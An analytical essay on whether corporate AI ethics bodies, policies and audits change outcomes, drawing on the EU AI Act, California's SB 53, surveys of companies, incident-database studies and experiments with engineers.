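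The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, were due in August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Companies can prepare early, as the start-up that Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied did, but the high-risk duties themselves have yet to take effect.

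SB 53 addresses the fear of retaliation that many ethics workers described. Large developers of the most advanced models must give staff an anonymous way to report dangers and keep them informed about what happens next. The law also bans retaliation against employees who manage the most serious risks. Under the law, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Someone who objects to a biased hiring tool or a chatbot that flirts with children would have to rely on other laws for protection.

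SB 53 probably does not explain why companies publish safety frameworks, since OpenAI and Anthropic both had one by the end of 2023. The law allows fines for companies that fail to follow their own frameworks, which makes their promises more costly to break. But each company still writes its own framework and can revise it if it publishes its reasons. New York has a similar law that has not yet taken effect.

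In Edelman's history of civil rights law, judges came to accept employers' procedures as proof of fair treatment. This is a reason for caution about all four, because a regulator that checks only whether a company has a framework, a risk assessment or a compliance officer could make the same mistake. Meta's housing adverts were easier to supervise because the settlement included a number, and outsiders could run adverts to test whether the software had changed.

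## What studies across many companies have measured

Researchers could test Meta's housing adverts from outside the company by placing their own. Most studies of ethics officers, committees and audits instead rely on accounts from the people who do the work. These studies describe in detail how companies organise the work and what hinders it, but few measure its effect on anyone outside.

### 161 studies of practitioners

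The review by Deng and colleagues is the largest collection of this research. They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched computer science and other databases, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They included only peer-reviewed papers published between 2018 and August 2025 that drew on interviews, surveys, workshops or similar work with people in industry who deal with AI.

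That rule excluded papers that examined a system without studying the people who made it. It would have excluded the outside tests of face recognition software and of Meta's adverts, even though they measured what the software did. The review therefore shows only that researchers who study practitioners have rarely measured outcomes.

The 106 interview studies averaged 27 participants. Surveys appeared in 28 papers and workshops in 26, and some papers combined methods. Deng and colleagues do not name the two controlled experiments, but neither can be the 2018 test of a code of ethics by McNamara and colleagues, because the review's oldest papers date from 2019.

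Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research and are therefore assessing their own employer's industry. All nine had also published papers that met its inclusion criteria, so they were partly reviewing their own work. They are still fairly critical of the industry. The review's narrow geographic coverage is a bigger limitation, as only nine of the 161 papers included participants from Asia.

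### More testing, but low priority

The change over time is clearest in fairness testing. In the earlier studies, many participants had never tested for fairness, and some developers found biases "by happenstance". Studies from 2023 onward more often describe established procedures, and for some developers testing has become a habit. Some companies also include good documentation in employees' performance targets, which the ethics owners whom Metcalf's team interviewed around 2018 had struggled to achieve.

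Part of this trend may be due to differences in who was interviewed. By 2024 a researcher could recruit people with "responsible AI" in their job titles, who were scarce in 2019 and would naturally describe a more established practice. Emmanuelle Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They also thought their field had come to take AI ethics more seriously, though this is their impression rather than a measurement.

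Routine testing can also be done badly. Deng and colleagues describe developers who ran every fairness metric in a software toolkit without understanding them, then justified the model with the ones they picked. Other developers tried to remove bias by deleting the field for sex, which does little if the model can infer sex from other details. More than 120 of the papers report that even people assigned to this work often lack the expertise.

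The many complaints that companies give ethics work low priority are hard to dismiss, but the number of papers that mention the problem doesn't measure its size. The support a team gets also may not reflect how much harm it prevents. Practitioners can describe what they found and recommended and what managers decided, but they seldom see what then happened to the people affected, which is the last of the five steps from review to effect.

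Commercial pressure may not be the only reason ethical concerns get lost. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI for fighting human trafficking, including police officers, researchers and people at charities. Many were strongly committed to the purpose of their systems, yet they narrowed or postponed some ethical concerns because their professions and institutions had taught them to recognise different problems. A police investigator may think first about evidence, and a support worker about a survivor's safety. Fourteen interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they suggest that removing the profit motive would not make every reviewer notice the same harms.

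### How many companies have ethics bodies

Surveys of executives give a better idea of how common these bodies are. For *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024), Reuel, Connolly and colleagues surveyed 1,000 large organisations in February and March of that year.

| Arrangement | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Responsible AI team drawn from several disciplines | 51.8% |
| AI ethics board or equivalent | 45.5% |
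| Some or all responsibility spread across business units | 45.5% |
| Dedicated top-executive role | 25.2% |

These figures are probably too high for companies in general. The researchers left out companies with annual revenue below about $500 million, and looked for ones that had identified specific AI risks or expected AI regulation within five years. Every respondent was a senior executive involved in or informed about responsible AI, who had a reason to describe their company favourably. Four of the seven authors worked at Accenture, a consultancy.

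Reuel and colleagues also gave each company two scores out of 100. The organisational score covered matters such as governance, risk management and training. The operational score covered safeguards in the AI systems themselves, such as tests for bias or protection against attacks. Only 0.8% of companies reached the top level on the operational score, compared with 9% on the organisational score, and none reached it on both. The average operational score was about 35, and 7% of companies scored zero.

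The scoring exaggerates this gap, which looks like decoupling. Companies earned partial credit for a half-developed organisational process, but a safeguard counted only if it was fully in operation. A company that needs ten safeguards, has four running and is still introducing the other six would get an operational score of 40. If each unfinished safeguard earned half credit, it would score 70 and move up a level.

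The main results also do not compare the 45.5% of companies that have an ethics board with the rest, so they do not show whether companies with a board had more safeguards running.

Companies more exposed to regulation had lower scores on both measures, which seems to count against the outside-pressure view. Reuel and colleagues suggest that regulation and risk make the work more complicated. Regulated companies may also judge themselves more strictly, or work in fields where safeguards are harder to build. The survey covers a single point in time, so it cannot show whether a company improves after a new law.

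Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives more recent figures, from a survey conducted with the consultancy McKinsey. The share of companies with no responsible AI policies fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. Companies also named the function primarily responsible for governing AI.

| Function with primary responsibility | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Information security | 21% | 21% |
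| Risk and compliance | 13% | 19% |
| Dedicated AI governance roles | 14% | 17% |
| Internal audit or ethics | 4% | 5% |
| No function | 9% | 5% |

The report's summary says that AI governance roles "grew 17%", but its chart shows a rise from 14% to 17% of companies. Ethics staff and internal auditors rarely have the main responsibility, although nearly half the companies in the earlier survey had an ethics board. The surveys had different samples, but their results are compatible because a company can have an ethics board and still put its security department in charge.

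### Policies and practice

*An Open Letter to the New Chief AI Officer* (Petre, 2026) reports a similar difference between policy and practice. In June 2026, the company Ethisphere surveyed 134 senior ethics and compliance leaders. Nearly 75% had a written policy on using AI, but only 28% monitored or audited how employees used AI tools, and 13% required staff to document AI-assisted work.

Petre is Ethisphere's head of marketing, and the letter urges companies to invest in the kind of governance that ethics and compliance departments provide. The sample is small, and most questions concerned employees' use of AI rather than products sold to the public. But respondents were reporting a weakness in their own programmes, so the low figure for monitoring is more believable than a high one would have been.

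Ethisphere also has data on companies that entered its ethics ranking and that it considers to have especially mature ethics programmes. In the previous two years, 42% of them had carried out a separate audit of responsible AI use, while 79% had done so for gifts and entertainment. Companies have been auditing gifts for much longer, so the difference may shrink.

Answers to these surveys seem to depend on the respondent's job. Only 13.4% of the executives in Reuel's survey said that responsible AI slowed innovation and product launches, and just 1.5% of Ethisphere's respondents named resistance from leaders as an obstacle. By contrast, 13 of the 17 mostly technical staff in Hadley's study of review committees described a tension with profit. Executives may sincerely support the work but not see how their deadlines affect it, or they may be reluctant to criticise themselves. A survey of executives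 and engineers at the same companies could help settle this.

### Whether policies reduce incidents

In the AI Index survey, 25% of respondents said that their responsible AI policies had reduced the number of incidents, up from 17% a year earlier. The survey did not measure whether incidents fell. If it had, this would be the most relevant figure in any of these surveys.

It is hard to reconcile with the finding that only 8% of companies reported any AI incidents in 2024, and the same share in 2025. Most of the 25% therefore probably weren't comparing one year's incidents with the next. They may have been thinking of minor faults that they did not count as incidents, or of an earlier period, or they may have assumed that the policies worked because nothing had gone wrong. Among the companies that did report incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%, but that group contained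 only about 40 of the roughly 500 companies in the latest survey.

McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) uses the same survey to argue that companies should make someone clearly responsible. Companies that did so, particularly through AI governance roles or internal audit and ethics teams, averaged 2.6 on a four-level maturity scale, compared with 1.8 for companies without a clearly responsible function. But governance is one of the five things the scale measures, so a company may have scored higher partly because it had someone in charge. The scale does not measure harm to customers or the public.

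McKinsey also reports that companies spending at least $25 million on responsible AI were far more likely to gain substantial profits from AI, and calls this spending "a key enabler of sustained value creation". The survey cannot establish that the spending increased profits, because company size may explain both. According to Stanford HAI, 41% of companies with revenue of at least $30 billion planned to spend at least $25 million, while most companies with revenue below $1 billion planned to spend under $5 million. Large companies may make more from AI for other reasons, such as having more data and engineers.

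### Studies of recorded incidents

Public records of AI failures do not rely on companies' opinions of themselves. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Incidents rose while policies spread, but companies were also using much more AI and journalists were paying more attention to it, so the rise does not mean the policies failed.

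Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, analysed 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in this database. They searched the reports for words suggesting that the organisation had monitored its system, reported the problem or taken the system out of use. They compared these signs with what the EU's AI Act and other rules call for.

Organisations detected only 24 of the 480 incidents through their own monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts revealed the rest. Of the 24, 87.5% at least partly met the AI Act's standard for monitoring a system after release, compared with 5.3% of the others.

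That difference is partly circular. The researchers used how an incident came to light as one sign of monitoring, so an organisation that found its own fault was likely to meet the standard for that reason alone. The standard was also hypothetical, since the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems had not taken effect. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that organisations that monitor their systems may be better run in general, and that faults they find and fix quietly may never enter the database. Because such faults may be missing, the study doesn't show that companies find only 5% of their faults.

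The researchers also found signs that someone had recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5% of the incidents, a result closer to a changed outcome. This usually happened only after the harm, and in response to outside pressure. The finding gives some support to the outside-pressure view, although a database of public failures will contain many cases in which the public applied pressure.

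Mumtaz and colleagues did not record whether the organisations had an ethics officer or committee. None of the surveys compares incidents, complaints or error rates at companies with and without them. Such a comparison would be difficult, partly because people define and report incidents inconsistently, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) explains.

Raw incident counts could be misleading. In a hypothetical comparison of 50 companies with ethics committees and 50 without, the companies with committees have three times as many reported incidents but five times as many AI products. They therefore have 40% fewer reported incidents per product.

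| Invented figures | With committees | Without committees |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 30 | 10 |
| AI products | 1,000 | 200 |
| Reported incidents per 100 products | 3 | 5 |
| True rate if the public hears of 60% and 25% of incidents | 5 | 20 |
| True rate if the public hears of 30% and 50% of incidents | 10 | 10 |

The committees look harmful in the first row and useful in the third. The benefit is larger than it appears if committees make companies more open about their faults, as in the fourth row, but there may be no benefit if they help companies keep faults quiet, as in the last row. Even the true rates would not prove that the committees caused the difference, because careful companies may be more likely to set up a committee.

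### A code of ethics and a story about a lift

Controlled experiments deal with this problem by assigning the treatment at random. McNamara and colleagues tested a code of ethics on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, using 11 short scenarios, and found that it made no discernible difference to their decisions.

With samples of this size, the experiment could have missed a small effect. It also measured what people said they would do in an imaginary situation.

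*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a more effective way of getting engineers' attention. The researchers first spent about 22 hours observing meetings at a technology organisation that wanted its staff to adopt responsible AI practices. Its governance team had prepared templates, training and step-by-step instructions, but data scientists mostly ignored them. In the project meetings that the governance team attended, responsible AI came up only once, in passing. One team filled in its assessment templates afterwards, solely to show clients that it had complied.

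The researchers thought engineers had heard so many familiar stories about biased AI that they no longer applied them to their own work. The researchers therefore used a language model to write surprising and severe stories about the kind of system each person was building. In one, software for scheduling lift repairs learns that hardly anyone uses the accessible lift and keeps postponing its maintenance, until a disabled employee is trapped inside for hours.

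They tested the stories on 29 practitioners, a small sample. Those who read the surprising stories spent ten times as long looking for possible harms as those who read ordinary ones, and added five times as many new categories of harm. This is a large effect on finding a problem, the first of the five steps, but the experiment did not measure whether participants later changed any software at work. Three of the researchers, including Deng, also worked on the review of 161 studies.

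### Putting someone in charge of diversity

The best large study of whether internal bodies change results concerns employment rather than AI. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly followed 708 private-sector workplaces in the United States from 1971 to 2002. They combined a survey of when employers adopted diversity programmes with the workforce figures that employers had to file with the federal government. This let them see whether the share of managers who were white women, Black women or Black men rose after a workplace adopted each programme.

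The broadest gains came from measures that made someone responsible for progress, such as diversity committees, specialist diversity staff and affirmative action plans. Mentoring and networking programmes had modest effects. Diversity training and performance reviews that judged managers on diversity had the least effect. Training and several other programmes worked better at workplaces that had made someone responsible.

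This result is some of the strongest evidence that such bodies are not only for show. Dobbin, a sociologist and co-author, also helped document how employers set up offices in response to civil rights law, and some of those offices evidently did change who became a manager. Both this result and the code of ethics experiment suggest that telling people about a goal achieves less than giving someone the job of pursuing it.

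The researchers followed the same workplaces over time, which let them rule out lasting differences between workplaces as an explanation for the gains. But the study was not an experiment like the Gujarat trial. An employer might have created a committee just as its leaders became more committed to diversity, and that commitment, rather than the committee, might have produced some of the gains.

An AI ethics committee may have less effect than a diversity committee. A diversity committee can count managers every year, but an AI committee may have no agreed measure of the harm it is supposed to prevent. Promoting a qualified woman also costs an employer much less than cancelling a product. The comparison is closest for problems such as a hiring model that ranks women lower, where a company can make one person responsible for reducing a measurable gap and check a year later whether it has shrunk.
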